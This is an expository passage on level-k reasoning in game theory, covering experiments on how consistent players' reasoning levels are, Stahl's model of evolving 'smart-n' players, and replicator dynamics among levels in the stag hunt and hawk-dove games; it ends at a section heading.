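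Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, used this game and the guessing game to find out what people were thinking. They followed a method that Burchardi and Penczynski introduced in 2014. The 72 subjects, at the University of Virginia, played in teams of two. Each person proposed a choice to her teammate and wrote one message to argue for it, before seeing the teammate's proposal. The message is her only way to influence her teammate, so she has a reason to spell out her thinking. Research assistants first read the messages without the choices, and noted the lowest level that fitted each message and the naive behaviour the writer started from. They then looked at the choices too and noted the highest level that fitted.

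In the guessing game with a target of two thirds, the average proposal was 36.6, almost the same as in Nagel's experiment 31 years earlier. Thirty-five people revealed what they expected naive players to guess. Their expectations averaged 57.6, somewhat above the usual assumption of 50, though 13 of them said exactly 50. Eleven people, or 15%, were clearly at level 0, and their proposals averaged 49.8. This suggests that real level-0 players exist, although many estimates put their share near zero, and that others have a fairly accurate idea of how they play.

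In the extreme 11–20 game, the same method gave a different result. The assistants classified 31 people as level 0, but only 12 of them proposed 20. Eight proposed 19, and the rest were spread over the other numbers. Higher-level players' beliefs about naive play matched neither this behaviour nor the standard assumption that all naive players choose 20. Someone who picks 19 because it is nearly the largest certain amount is at level 0, but under the standard model she would be classified as reasoning nine steps. The usual assumption about level 0 can therefore fail even in a close variant of the game that Arad and Rubinstein designed to make level 0 obvious.

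### Does a person keep the same level?

Evolution can select among levels only if people keep their level from one game to another. Similar distributions of levels in many experiments do not establish this, because individuals could switch levels while the share of people at each level stays the same.

In an early check, Stahl and Wilson estimated each person's type from nine of their games and then tested whether behaviour in three others fitted the same type. For 35 of 48 people, the probability that their type was the same was at least 15%, which is a low threshold. Georganas and colleagues set a stricter test by estimating levels separately in each game.

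Georganas and colleagues had 116 subjects at Ohio State University play four "undercutting" games and the six guessing games mentioned above, all without feedback. In the simplest undercutting game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less, or by picking 4 when the other picks something higher. Level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2, and all higher levels pick 1, the equilibrium. The researchers then calculated how often a person had the same level in two different games.

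| Pair of games | Same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games and guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Subjects' levels were moderately consistent within the undercutting games, hardly consistent within the guessing games, and not at all consistent between the two families of games. Thirty-nine percent of subjects had the same level in all four undercutting games, while only 6% did in all six guessing games.

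Even if everyone thinks further in some games than in others, people could keep the same rank relative to one another, but they tended to do so only in the undercutting games. If one person had a higher level than another in one undercutting game, she was more than three times as likely to be above him as below him in another undercutting game. In the guessing games, the two outcomes were almost equally likely. A person who ranked above another in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to rank below him than above him in the guessing games.

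Georganas and colleagues conclude that people have several rules of thumb and that the game affects which one they use. Undercutting games come as a payoff table with the actions in a natural order, which probably encourages people to think about best replies. In the guessing games, even giving players a dominant strategy made little difference to what they chose, which is hard to explain with any rule that involves working out best replies.

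Other evidence gives more support to the idea that people's levels last. Camerer told them that in a set of 22 matrix games, people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their average level in the second half. Average levels were also higher in the second half. Matrix games are closer to the undercutting games, so this fits their findings. Selection is hard to apply to a trait that helps in one family of games but is unrelated to behaviour in the next, because the trait would spread or decline for reasons that differ from game to game.

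### Ability, opponents and the choice of depth

Georganas and colleagues found that tests of mental ability mostly failed to predict people's levels. Before the games, their subjects took an IQ test, a memory test, a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, three trick questions to which the obvious answer is wrong, and a puzzle about bidding for a company. The emotion test, which also helps to diagnose autism, was an exception in the undercutting games, where people at levels 0 and 1 scored worse on it than those at level 2 or the equilibrium. Good scores on the trick questions went with higher earnings, but high levels did not. People at level 2 had the highest expected earnings, because most of their opponents were at level 1.

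Most other studies find a link between people's levels and their cognitive ability. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) cites six of them. In one, Gill and Prowse (2016) had people play the guessing game repeatedly and fitted a level-k model with learning to their choices. People with greater cognitive ability had higher levels, and so did people who were more agreeable and emotionally stable. So the link is fairly well established within a game, which is compatible with the finding that levels persist only weakly from one game to another.

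Higher-level players also take longer to choose, according to two other studies that Gill and Rosokha cite. This suggests that deeper reasoning takes effort, and people may decide how much effort to make. In a model that Alaoui and Penta (2016) built on this idea, a player stops reasoning when the mental effort of one more round outweighs its value. Higher stakes raise the value of thinking and so can lead to more of it. But even someone who has worked out five steps will act as level 2 if she thinks her opponent is at level 1.

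Georganas and colleagues tested whether people adjust to their opponents. Everyone played each game against a random opponent, the top scorer on the quizzes, and the bottom scorer. People chose higher levels against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer in the undercutting games, but not in the guessing games. Some people who played the equilibrium action in the undercutting games did so against everyone, apparently from stubbornness, since it is a poor reply to a level-1 player.

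If people choose their depth in this way, their level in any one game depends partly on the stakes and their opponents. The trait they could instead carry from game to game, and perhaps pass on, is their capacity to reason or how much effort reasoning takes them.

### When the starting point moves

In life, people usually have some experience with games similar to the one they face. If they respond to that experience by thinking further ahead, their levels rise, but they could instead keep the same depth of reasoning and start from what others did last time. First plays matter in either case because, as Crawford and colleagues argue, they help predict where a group will end up, even when it learns to play an equilibrium.

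Nagel's groups saw all the guesses after each round, and guesses fell quickly in the groups with a target below one. With a target of two thirds, 163 of the 201 changes from one round to the next were downward. One of these groups had averages of 39.7, 28.6, 20.2 and 16.7 over its four rounds. A level-2 player in that group who started from the previous round's average instead of from 50 would guess 17.6 in the second round, 12.7 in the third and 9.0 in the fourth, so her guess roughly halves even though she reasons no further than before.

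Nagel classified the later guesses in this way, by the number of steps from the previous round's average. For the four groups with a target of two thirds, the shares were:

| Guess | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the previous average | 13.4% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| Level 0 | 14.9% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Level 1 | 20.9% | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| Level 2 | 31.3% | 46.2% | 47.8% |
| Level 3 | 11.9% | 17.9% | 25.3% |
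| Higher | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |

Level 2 is the most common level in every round, and Nagel concluded that people do not reason more and more deeply. But the table also shows some upward movement, with level 1's share halving between rounds 2 and 4 and level 3's doubling. The fourth-round figures are shaky because the average had fallen so far that the guesses counted as level 3 span less than two points. Still, most of the change across rounds came from the moving starting point, and a smaller part from rising levels.

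Nagel preferred a simpler explanation, in which players learn without needing to think about other people's reasoning. She divided each guess by the previous round's average to get an adjustment factor, and compared it with the factor that would have won. The explanation predicts that players who guessed too high will lower their factor in the next round, and that those who guessed too low will raise it. This prediction was right 73% of the time on average. A rule that everyone always lowers the factor, as they would if they were steadily climbing levels, was right only 58% of the time.

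The groups with a target of four thirds learned much faster. Their best reply was 100 from the second round on, and the share of players who chose it rose from 16% in that round to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. With a target below one, the best reply keeps changing, and even in the fourth round hardly anyone chose 0.

### How successful rules grow

Stahl, who also analysed Nagel's data, proposed in 1996 that people learn which rule to use. A player has some probability of using each level's rule, and after every round she shifts probability towards the rules that would have done well.

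A simple version shows how close this is to selection. Let wₖ be the probability that a player uses level k, and let uₖ be what level k would have earned in the last round. She multiplies each wₖ by e^(βuₖ), where β measures how strongly she reacts to payoffs, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new wₖ = wₖ e^(βuₖ) / Σ wⱼ e^(βuⱼ).

If β is small, the change in wₖ is approximately

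β wₖ (uₖ − ū),

where ū is the average payoff of the rules, weighted by their probabilities. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in one person's head instead of shares of a population.

A player starts with a probability of 25% on each of levels 0 to 3 and plays the 11–20 game against the Tel Aviv students. On average, these levels earn 20, 20.2, 20.4 and 23 shekels. If β is 0.1, payoffs equal these averages and the students don't change how they play, the probability of level 3 rises to 31% after one round and 84% after ten. If the students learn too, more of them will ask for 17, and level 4 will become better than level 3.

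Learning is only partly analogous to natural selection. A learner can credit a rule she did not use if she can work out what it would have earned, whereas natural selection rewards only the payoffs that individuals actually receive. Learning can also happen within minutes. As in natural selection, though, a rule that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

Other models let people learn about their opponents. Ho and Su's dynamic level-k model (2013) applies to games in which players move in turn, and a player revises her belief about the other's level as she watches the moves. In the Bayesian level-k model of Ho, Park and Su (2021), level 0 also adjusts to past play, while higher-level players update their beliefs about which levels they face and change their own levels accordingly. Ho, Park and Su found both kinds of learning in guessing games, only the adjustment of level 0 in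 a game where firms choose how much to produce, and only the changes of level in private-value auctions. People therefore seem unlikely to learn in the same way in all games.

### Levels in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Measuring people's levels round by round reveals little in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because every level from 1 upwards defects in a single round. Gill and Rosokha instead defined levels over whole strategies, meaning plans for how to respond to everything that might happen during the game.

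They used data from their earlier experiment with 394 students at Purdue University. Each student played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new opponent. In every round, two defectors got 25 points each, and a lone defector got 50 while the cooperator got 12. Two cooperators got 32, 40 or 48 points each, depending on the student's group. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

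At the start of each game, each student picked one of ten strategies to play for her. The strategies included always defecting, always cooperating, tit-for-tat (which copies the opponent's last move), "grim" strategies that stop cooperating for good after one or two defections, and one that chose at random. In the first and last games, students also estimated what percentage of others would choose each strategy, and earned more money for more accurate estimates.

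Level 0 picks each of the ten strategies with equal probability, and levels 1 and 2 build on that as usual. A person fits a level if her stated belief is close to the one that level implies and her strategy is close to a best reply to it. Gill and Rosokha measured closeness by the proportion of the possible payoff that a person gives up. Because almost nobody fits either level when very little error is allowed, and almost everybody fits both when a lot is, they chose the amount that puts the most people in exactly one level, which was 11.3% for the first game and 11.8% for the last.

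| | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

They also assigned each person who fit both levels to one of them by reducing the allowed error until only one level fit. This lowered the share of people at level 1 from 41.6% to 28.9% and raised the share at level 2 from 27.7% to 37.1%. They did not look for higher levels, because repeatedly working out best replies among ten strategies seemed implausibly hard.

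The students' choices alone were not always enough to identify their levels. Among the students for whom cooperation paid 32, one chose to always defect and was certain that everyone else would too, which is level 2. Another made the same choice but expected half of the others to always defect and the other half to punish each defection with two of their own, a belief that fits neither level.

A higher level did not mean less cooperation. When cooperation paid 32, level-1 students started by defecting 76% of the time, level-2 students expected 72% of people to do so, and 84% of level-2 students chose always to defect. When cooperation paid 48, no level-2 student chose a strategy that starts with defection. Gill and Rosokha classified people partly by these beliefs, so the classification itself produces some of this agreement. But they did not need to assume that level-2 students would be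 right about level-1 students.

Cognitive ability also mattered. Gill and Rosokha measured it with a test of completing visual patterns. Among students who fit only one level, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9 percentage point higher chance of being at level 2. That chance was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first. The effect of experience was about the same for more and less able students, and both effects remained when Gill and Rosokha changed the allowed error or assigned every student to one of the two levels.

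These results support Stahl's view that people climb levels with practice, but students may instead be responding to how past opponents played. In Gill and Rosokha's model, level 0 picks its strategy at random in the 25th game just as in the first, so the starting point never changes. A student who has met many defectors will expect defection, and may defect in reply without thinking about anybody's reasoning. Nagel's method would put her at level 1, because she best-responds to past play, but she counts as level 2 in Gill and Rosokha's table. Separating the two explanations would require a model of how people update their beliefs from game to game, which Gill and Rosokha leave to future research.

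## Stahl's model of evolving intelligence, and what new games change

Experiments can show how deeply people reason today, but we need a model in which deep and shallow reasoners compete to find out whether evolution favours deep reasoning. Stahl's *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, a 1991 working paper published as a journal article in 1993, introduced the first such model. Game theorists mostly took it for granted that players were, in Stahl's phrase, "super-intelligent". Evolution would justify that assumption if smarter players reliably had more offspring, but Stahl found that they don't.

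Ordinary evolutionary models can't answer Stahl's question. Even if we read the replicator equation as describing intelligent people who switch to whichever action gives a higher payoff, everyone has the ability to switch, so selection never acts on that ability. Stahl made depth of reasoning the inherited trait.

### Dumb players and smart players

A "dumb" player in Stahl's model always takes the same action, and there is one dumb type for each action in the game. A "smart-1" player knows how many dumb players there are and what they do. She doesn't know what anyone else will do, so she considers every action that is a best reply to at least one guess about the others. A smart-2 player also knows how many smart-1 players there are and what they do. She assumes that the rest of the population will avoid any action that a smart-1 player would reject. Higher levels are defined in the same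 way.

To put this exactly, let sⱼ be the population share of level j, with the dumb players as level 0, and let μⱼ be the mix of actions that level j chooses. A smart-n player thinks that the population's play could be any mixture of the form

s₀μ₀ + … + sₙ₋₁μₙ₋₁ + (1 − s₀ − … − sₙ₋₁) r,

where r is any mixture of the actions that level n − 1 still considers. The actions she considers are the best replies to at least one of these mixtures. Each higher level knows more about the population, so it never considers an action that a lower smart level has rejected.

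If several actions remain, the player takes the one that comes highest in her inherited ranking of actions. Stahl preferred this to a fixed rule, such as choosing at random, because selection can then favour some rankings over others.

In the stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice if more than three quarters of the others do it. Suppose that 40% of the population are dumb, half of them stag hunters and half hare hunters, and that 30% are smart-1 and 30% smart-2. A smart-1 player knows that at least 20% of people hunt stag and at least 20% hunt hare, so the share of stag hunters could be anything from 20% to 80%, and either action could be a best reply. If half of the smart-1 players rank stag first, that half hunts stag and the other half hunts hare. A smart-2 player then knows that at least 35% of people hunt stag and at least 35% hunt hare. The share of stag hunters is therefore at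 most 65%, so all smart-2 players hunt hare.

Hare hunters earn 3 and stag hunters only 1.4, so the stag hunters start to decline. Once dumb hare hunters exceed a quarter of the population, smart-1 players see that stag can no longer be the better choice, and those who rank stag first switch to hare. The dumb stag hunters can't switch and die out.

| | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
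| Dumb, hunts stag | 20% | 0% |
| Dumb, hunts hare | 20% | 28% |
| Smart-1 | 30% | 30% |
| Smart-2 | 30% | 42% |

Smart-2 players gain the most because none of them ever hunted stag. But their advantage lasts only while someone still hunts stag. After that, the dumb hare hunters earn the same as the smart players, and the population shares stop changing.

Smart-n players differ from level-k players in what they know and how certain they are. A level-1 player replies to an imaginary opponent who chooses at random, while a smart-1 player knows what the actual dumb players do, which changes overall as some dumb types outbreed others. A level-2 player is sure that everyone else is level 1, and a player in the cognitive hierarchy model ignores everyone at her own level or above. A smart-2 player allows for players at her own level or above but can't predict them exactly. In hawk-dove, for example,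 a level-1 player must play dove. If 40% of players are dumb, split evenly between hawks and doves, a smart-1 player might reasonably play either.

Stahl lets each type's share grow at a rate proportional to its payoff minus the average, as in the replicator equation, but in discrete periods. He does this because, as in the stag hunt example, a small change in the shares can make many smart players change their action at once, and an equation in continuous time is poorly suited to such jumps.

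### Being right is as good as being smart

Stahl assumes that every dumb type, and every smart type up to some top level, is present at the start. His first result is that actions that aren't rationalizable die out, just as they do when everybody's action is fixed. For example, in the miniature traveller's dilemma, with claims from 2 to 5, a claim of 5 earns less than the average earnings of nine players who claim 4 and one who claims 2, whatever the rest of the population does. The share of dumb players who claim 5 therefore shrinks at a steady rate compared with a weighted average of the shares of dumb players who claim 4 and 2. That average can't exceed 1, so the share of players who claim 5 goes to zero. The same reasoning then applies to a claim of 4, and then to a claim of 3. Smart players speed this up because they never claim 5.

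In the end, everybody claims 2. The smart travellers have worked out that they should, and the surviving dumb ones never claim anything else. The airline then pays them all the same amount, so, as Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart", and the proportions of the levels stop changing.

This result concerns only survival. In the full game, with claims up to 100, a traveller who always claims 2 gets at most $4, while travellers with high claims may get over $90 each. This type could become extremely rare before the others' claims come down. Stahl proves that its share stays above some positive number, which could be tiny.

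The same principle holds in games with several rationalizable actions, provided that the population's play settles down. It must then settle at a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some action would keep earning more than the average, and the dumb players who use it would keep multiplying. At least one action is a best reply both to the final play and to play shortly before it, and smart players of every level keep that action among their options. Every level thus includes some players who rank it first, and they earn the same as the dumb players who always take it. Selection therefore never removes a level entirely.

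If play never settles, dumb players might do worse, but Stahl shows that they can't disappear when there is a highest level of smartness. If they became vanishingly rare, they would stop affecting the smart players' reasoning, and each smart type would take the same action in every period. That type would then grow at the same rate as the dumb type with the same action, so it would be vanishing too. But the levels can't all vanish, since their shares add up to 1. With no highest level, Stahl couldn't rule out that the population would keep moving to ever higher levels. That outcome would give standard theory little support, because play would never reach an equilibrium. He also left open whether selection could eliminate a particular smart level when play doesn't settle.

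Strict equilibria, where each player's action is the only best reply to the other's, remain stable when some players are smart, in that a population that starts close enough to one still moves towards it. With many smart players and few dumb ones, however, the population may have to start much closer. If a change in the shares makes a new action worth considering, a large group of smart players may adopt it at once and carry the population away from the equilibrium.

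Stahl also considered a payoff penalty for maintaining a more capable brain. If this penalty rises with each level and eventually exceeds the highest payoff in the game, all levels beyond some point must die out. A smaller penalty still leaves a smart player slightly behind a dumb one who takes the same action.

### The objection from variety

One objection is that the model repeats a single game forever, so a dumb player only has to be born with a strategy that works in that game. If people faced many different games, a strategy that worked in one would fail in the next, and the ability to reason should become an advantage.

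Stahl anticipated this objection. He agreed that smart players would probably beat dumb players who took the same action in every game, but thought this restriction was unreasonable. Simple animals can tell one kind of object from another, so a dumb player could inherit a separate action for each game. With M actions in each of N possible games, there are Mᴺ such fixed programs. For the stag hunt, hawk-dove and the prisoner's dilemma, that makes eight, one of which is "hunt hare, play dove, confess". If all eight are present, the ones that happen to suit the population do as well as any reasoner.

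If there were infinitely many games, the programs could sort them into classes. Stahl suggested that in games with two actions, it may be enough to recognise whether the first action is dominant, the second is, or neither is. Even if variety did eliminate the dumb players, he expected smart-1 players to replace them as the lucky ones. In any given game, smart-1 players would soon behave much like dumb players restricted to the reasonable actions, so even smarter players would have no advantage over them.

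The logic is sound, but with two actions, the number of programs doubles with each additional game. For 105 games (the number in an experiment described below), there are 2¹⁰⁵, or about 4 × 10³¹, programs. No population could contain more than a minute fraction of them. Since the replicator equation can't create a type that is absent at the start, the program that is right in every game would almost certainly never exist. The classes solve this problem only by treating very different games alike. The stag hunt and hawk-dove both belong to the class where neither action is dominant, although the stag hunt rewards doing the same as the other player and hawk-dove rewards doing the opposite.

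### When new games keep arriving

In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, published in the American Economic Review in 2016, Robalino and Robson (2014) tested the objection with an endless supply of games. Their players know how much they value each outcome but, unlike Stahl's, don't know how much other players value it.

In the simplest version, the first player goes left or right, and the second player sees this and chooses between two outcomes. Suppose the outcomes on the left are worth 4 and 1 to the first player, and those on the right are worth 3 and 2. Going left is better if the second player prefers the outcome worth 4 to the one worth 1, and worse otherwise. If the first player knows nothing about the second player's preferences, she has an even chance of being wrong whichever way she goes.

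Naive players in this model treat each new game as unrelated to all the others. They can use any rule that depends on their own payoffs, but they always take a dominant action if they have one. They can even play a game perfectly if it comes up again. Sophisticated players watch second players' choices and remember the preferences those choices reveal. If a sophisticated player has seen second players choose one outcome over another, she can predict the same choice in a game she has never seen.

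Robalino and Robson illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. In a fight between two groups, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone scatters. The monkey may understand that the others are afraid of leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident in a losing fight, found that it worked, and repeated it. Only a monkey that understands the others' fear could use it in a different kind of situation.

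The sophisticated players have an advantage because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than games. Each period, a new outcome joins the pool, and the players then play a number of games, each with four outcomes drawn at random from the pool. When the pool grows from 100 outcomes to 101, it gains 100 new pairs but about 4 million new games. If the players play about 10,000 games (101²) before the next outcome arrives, they have time to see most of the new pairs but almost none of the new games.

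Robalino and Robson set the number of games in a period equal to the number of outcomes in the pool raised to a power α. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn. If α is above 3, naive players have time to meet nearly every game. Between 1 and 3, sophisticated players eventually know almost all the preferences that matter, while almost every game is still new to naive players. With A actions at each move instead of two, the upper limit is A² − 1.

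Within this range, one kind of sophisticated player takes over the whole population, except among those who move last and so have nothing to predict. The sophisticated players use what they know about the others' preferences to work backwards from the final move and choose their best action. Play therefore approaches the equilibrium that standard theory predicts for such games. The same holds in games with more than two stages, where players first learn the preferences of those who move last, then of those who move just before them, and so on.

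Sophistication still wins if it carries a small fitness penalty, because a naive player keeps making mistakes in a fixed proportion of new games, and the losses from these don't shrink over time. In Stahl's model the mistakes stop, so sophistication has no lasting advantage to offset the penalty. Robalino and Robson add that sophistication may even require less memory. With 100 outcomes, a naive player would have to store up to 100 million games to remember them all, while a sophisticated player would need to store only 4,950 preferences.

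For any particular sequence of games, some naive rule, like Stahl's lucky program, would make the right choice every time. But there are infinitely many possible rules, the population can contain only finitely many, and nobody can pick the right one without knowing which games will come up. Any naive rule in the population will almost certainly be wrong in some fixed share of new games. Stahl's reply to the objection therefore works when there is a short list of games and every program for them exists, but it fails when unfamiliar games keep appearing.

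Robalino and Robson's result doesn't imply that evolution favours high levels, though. The sophisticated players learn what others want, and each further stage of the game gives them more preferences to learn. They don't need to work out what others believe about their own reasoning, because everything they learn is common knowledge among them. Later players also see earlier moves, so the games lack the uncertainty about simultaneous choices that level-k models are meant to describe. The result also relies on the assumptions that preferences never change and that everyone who moves at the same stage has the same ones. Without these assumptions, what a player learned from one opponent could mislead her about the next.

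### Learning what others want

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson's *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2014, revised 2017) tested whether people learn in this way. The subjects were 174 students at Simon Fraser University, half of whom always moved first and half second. They played 90 rounds of the two-stage game, with a random partner each time. Students saw their own payoff for each outcome and a question mark in place of their partner's. The outcomes came from a fixed set of seven, which makes 105 possible games.

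In some games, the first mover can choose correctly without having learned anything, either because she has a dominant action or because the side where her own two payoffs have the higher average is the right choice. After round 15 the researchers removed the games with dominant actions, and after round 30 they removed those where this averaging rule gives the right answer. Anyone who followed the averaging rule in the last 60 rounds was therefore always wrong.

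First movers did worse when the averaging rule stopped working, then gradually improved. To explain the improvement, Kimbrough and colleagues compared two measures of experience. The first, how often a student had already played the same game, had no detectable effect. The second was how often she had seen second movers make each of the two choices that mattered in the current game, using the lower of the two counts. Each increase of one in this count raised the odds of a correct choice by about 8%. Once the researchers controlled for it, the number of rounds a student had played made no significant difference.

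These results suggest that people learned other players' preferences, not the games themselves. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that repeating a game had no detectable effect partly because they drew the games from a fairly large set, so games repeated less often. Second movers took their better option only about 90% of the time, which made their preferences harder to learn than in the theoretical model.

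The students also filled in two questionnaires on traits associated with autism. Those who reported more of these traits tended to learn second movers' preferences more slowly, with correlations of −0.28 and −0.22. These modest correlations are consistent with Georganas and colleagues' finding that people at the lowest levels in undercutting games were worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The ability that helps people in unfamiliar games may be a fairly general skill in understanding others, and only partly a skill at calculation.

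### Simulated players in unfamiliar games

Simulations can cover a wider range of games than proofs or laboratory sessions. In *Evolutionary stable solution concepts for initial play*, Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2019) evolved computer programs to play unfamiliar games. Each of 2,000 simulated players had two short programs, which started out random. One scored how good an action was as a reply to another, and the other combined both players' scores into a single rating for each pair of actions. The player then chose the pair with the highest rating, which gave her both an action and a guess about her opponent's.

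The players faced one another in 1,000 random games, with 2 to 10 actions for each side, and 10 new games replaced old ones after every round. In each round, the algorithm drew 50 groups of four players at random. It replaced the programs of the two worse players in each group with recombined and occasionally mutated copies of the better players' programs. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé ran the simulation 100 times, for 100,000 rounds each time.

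The evolved players handled familiar games sensibly, although they had never practised them. All of them confessed in the prisoner's dilemma. In another game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers ballet and the other football. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses their own favourite 60% of the time, and the simulated players did so 59% of the time. The 59% who chose their own favourite all expected the other player to give way, but only 41% of players did. A population can therefore behave almost as equilibrium theory predicts even though many of its members have mistaken beliefs. But the programs always had access to the opponent's payoffs, so this simulation is less informative about whether players who ignored those payoffs would have died out.

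An earlier contest among human programmers gave a result closer to level-k reasoning. According to Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé, Selten, Abbink, Buchta and Sadrieh (2003) had economics students write programs to play random games with three actions per player. The students improved their programs after every contest, and the programs increasingly played pure-strategy equilibria in games that had them. In the other games, the programs mostly worked through a series of best replies, as a level-k player does.

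*Evolutionary Strategies with Analogy Partitions in p-guessing Games* (Vié, 2021) suggests a different origin for levels, in which low-level players are those who stop searching for a better guess early. It simulates a single player of the guessing game who tests a set of guesses against one another in her head, keeps and combines the better ones, and repeats. When the target is always below the average, her guesses approach the equilibrium after about 20 repetitions. If she stops earlier, her guess looks like that of a level-k player with a low k. When the target is sometimes below the average and sometimes above it, and she has to use the same guess for both, she needs many more repetitions. This explanation fits the idea that people limit their mental effort, but the model has no competition between deep and shallow thinkers, so it can't show which of them would survive.

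Qi and Vul's *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* provides the most direct test of levels in changing games. It simulates seven types of player. Some assume that the opponent chooses at random, which makes them level 1. Others assume that the opponent is a level-1 player and estimate from her choices how much she wants to help or harm them, which makes them level 2 with an added ability to learn. (Qi and Vul number these levels 0 and 1.) The remaining type plays tit-for-tat. Each pair of types plays 100 rounds, with a new payoff table in every round, and the types then multiply according to their average earnings.

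The outcome depended on how much the games varied. When every game was some version of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat took over. When the games could be any symmetric game with two actions, tit-for-tat died out, and the population settled at about 70% selfish level-1 players and 30% selfish level-2 players. When the payoffs no longer had to be symmetric, the selfish level-2 players took over completely.

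Hawk-dove shows why level 2 did not win among the symmetric games. Two selfish level-2 players who have correctly judged each other to be selfish both expect a dove, so both play hawk and lose 2 each on average. A level-1 player in the same position plays dove and loses nothing. Qi and Vul note that in any symmetric game, a selfish level-2 player facing a selfish level-2 opponent who judges her to be selfish can never do better than a selfish level-1 player would. New games make modeling other people more useful, but the benefit still depends on how many others do the same.

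## Levels competing under the replicator equation

In Qi and Vul's simulations, a level-2 player's advantage depended on how many others also reasoned at level 2. Mohlin's 2012 article studies this kind of dependence with the same levels that experimenters estimate. Unlike Stahl's dumb players, Mohlin's players don't inherit a fixed action. They don't know how many players there are at each level. They also can't tell an opponent's level, so they treat all opponents alike. Mohlin finds that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions, though this depends mostly on the game.

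### From a game to a game between levels

Let aᵢ be the action of level i. When level i meets level j, it earns

Uᵢⱼ = u(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where u gives the payoffs of the original game. For level 0, which picks at random, U is an average over all the actions. These numbers form the payoff table of the game between levels. If xⱼ is the share of level j in the population, level i earns uᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼUᵢⱼ on average, and its share changes at the rate xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), as in any other replicator equation.

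The ratio xᵢ/xⱼ between two levels' shares grows at the proportional rate uᵢ − uⱼ, which doesn't depend on the population average ū. If two levels choose the same action, their payoffs are equal and the ratio stays constant.

In the level-k model, the payoff table stays fixed while the shares of the levels change. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Mohlin used in the 2009 draft, is harder to analyse because a player's action depends on the relative shares of the levels below hers. As these shares change, a whole level can suddenly switch to another action. A player's belief is undefined if all the levels below hers have disappeared.

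### Coordination: nothing to gain above level 1

In the stag hunt, level 1 hunts hare, and so does every level above it. The game between levels is therefore very simple:

| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Level 1 or higher | 3 | 3 |

Level 0 earns 1.5 + x₀ on average, which is always less than 3, so it dies out. The other levels keep their relative shares. If the population starts with a quarter at each of levels 0 to 3, it ends with a third at each of levels 1 to 3.

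The same thing happens in any game where each action is the only best reply to itself and a single action is the best reply to a random opponent. Level 1 takes that action, and so does every higher level. The action does better than random play against level 0, by definition, and against players who take it, since it is the only best reply to itself. Mohlin concludes that being above level 1 gives no advantage in these games.

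The population also can't reach the better equilibrium, in which everyone hunts stag and earns 4. A population of players with fixed actions can reach it, but here only level 0 ever hunts stag, and only half the time. As long as some players start above level 0, everyone ends up hunting hare, whatever the initial shares.

### Hawk-dove: a lasting mixture

With V = 2 and C = 6, level 1 plays dove and level 2 plays hawk, and a population is at its stable mix when a third of all actions are hawk. The game between levels 0, 1 and 2 is:

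| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (random) | 0.25 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Level 1 (dove) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Level 2 (hawk) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

No population made up of a single level is stable, because a player of another level would earn more. If everyone else is at level 0, a level-1 player earns 0.5 while the others earn 0.25. If everyone else is at level 1, a level-2 player earns 2 while the others earn 1. If everyone else is at level 2, they all fight and lose 2 on average, while a level-1 player backs off and loses nothing.

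The share of hawks is h = x₀/2 + x₂, since half of level 0 and all of level 2 play hawk. A hawk earns 2 − 4h and a dove 1 − h, so hawks do better when h is below one third and worse when it is above. Level 0 always earns exactly halfway between the two. The population therefore comes to rest when

x₀/2 + x₂ = 1/3,

at which point all three levels earn 2/3. Many mixtures satisfy this condition. At one extreme, there is no level 0 and the population is two thirds level 1 and one third level 2. At the other, it is two thirds level 0 and one third level 1. In all of them, level 1's share exceeds level 2's by exactly a third of the population.

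The mixture the population reaches depends on where it starts. Because level 0 earns the average of what the other two levels earn, the quantity x₀²/(x₁x₂) stays constant. Suppose each level starts with a third of the population. The hawk share is then a half, so doves gain at first. The quantity equals 1, and the only resting mixture with that value is 30% level 0, 51% level 1 and 18% level 2. Because the quantity is constant, level 0 also never dies out if all three levels are present at the start.

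As in Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé's simulation, behaviour matches the equilibrium although individuals' beliefs are wrong. Here this happens because selection has adjusted the number of people who hold each mistaken belief.

Adding deeper levels changes little. All even levels above 0 play hawk, so the condition becomes x₀/2 + x₂ + x₄ + … = 1/3.

Mohlin proves a similar result for the cognitive hierarchy model and for all two-action games of this type. If every level is present at the start, the population approaches the set of states where behaviour matches the stable mix, and no state with a single level is stable. In that model, the set also includes states where two thirds of people are level 0 and fewer than one third are level 1. In those states, level-2 players expect so many random opponents that they also play dove.

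### The traveller's dilemma: a race to the top level

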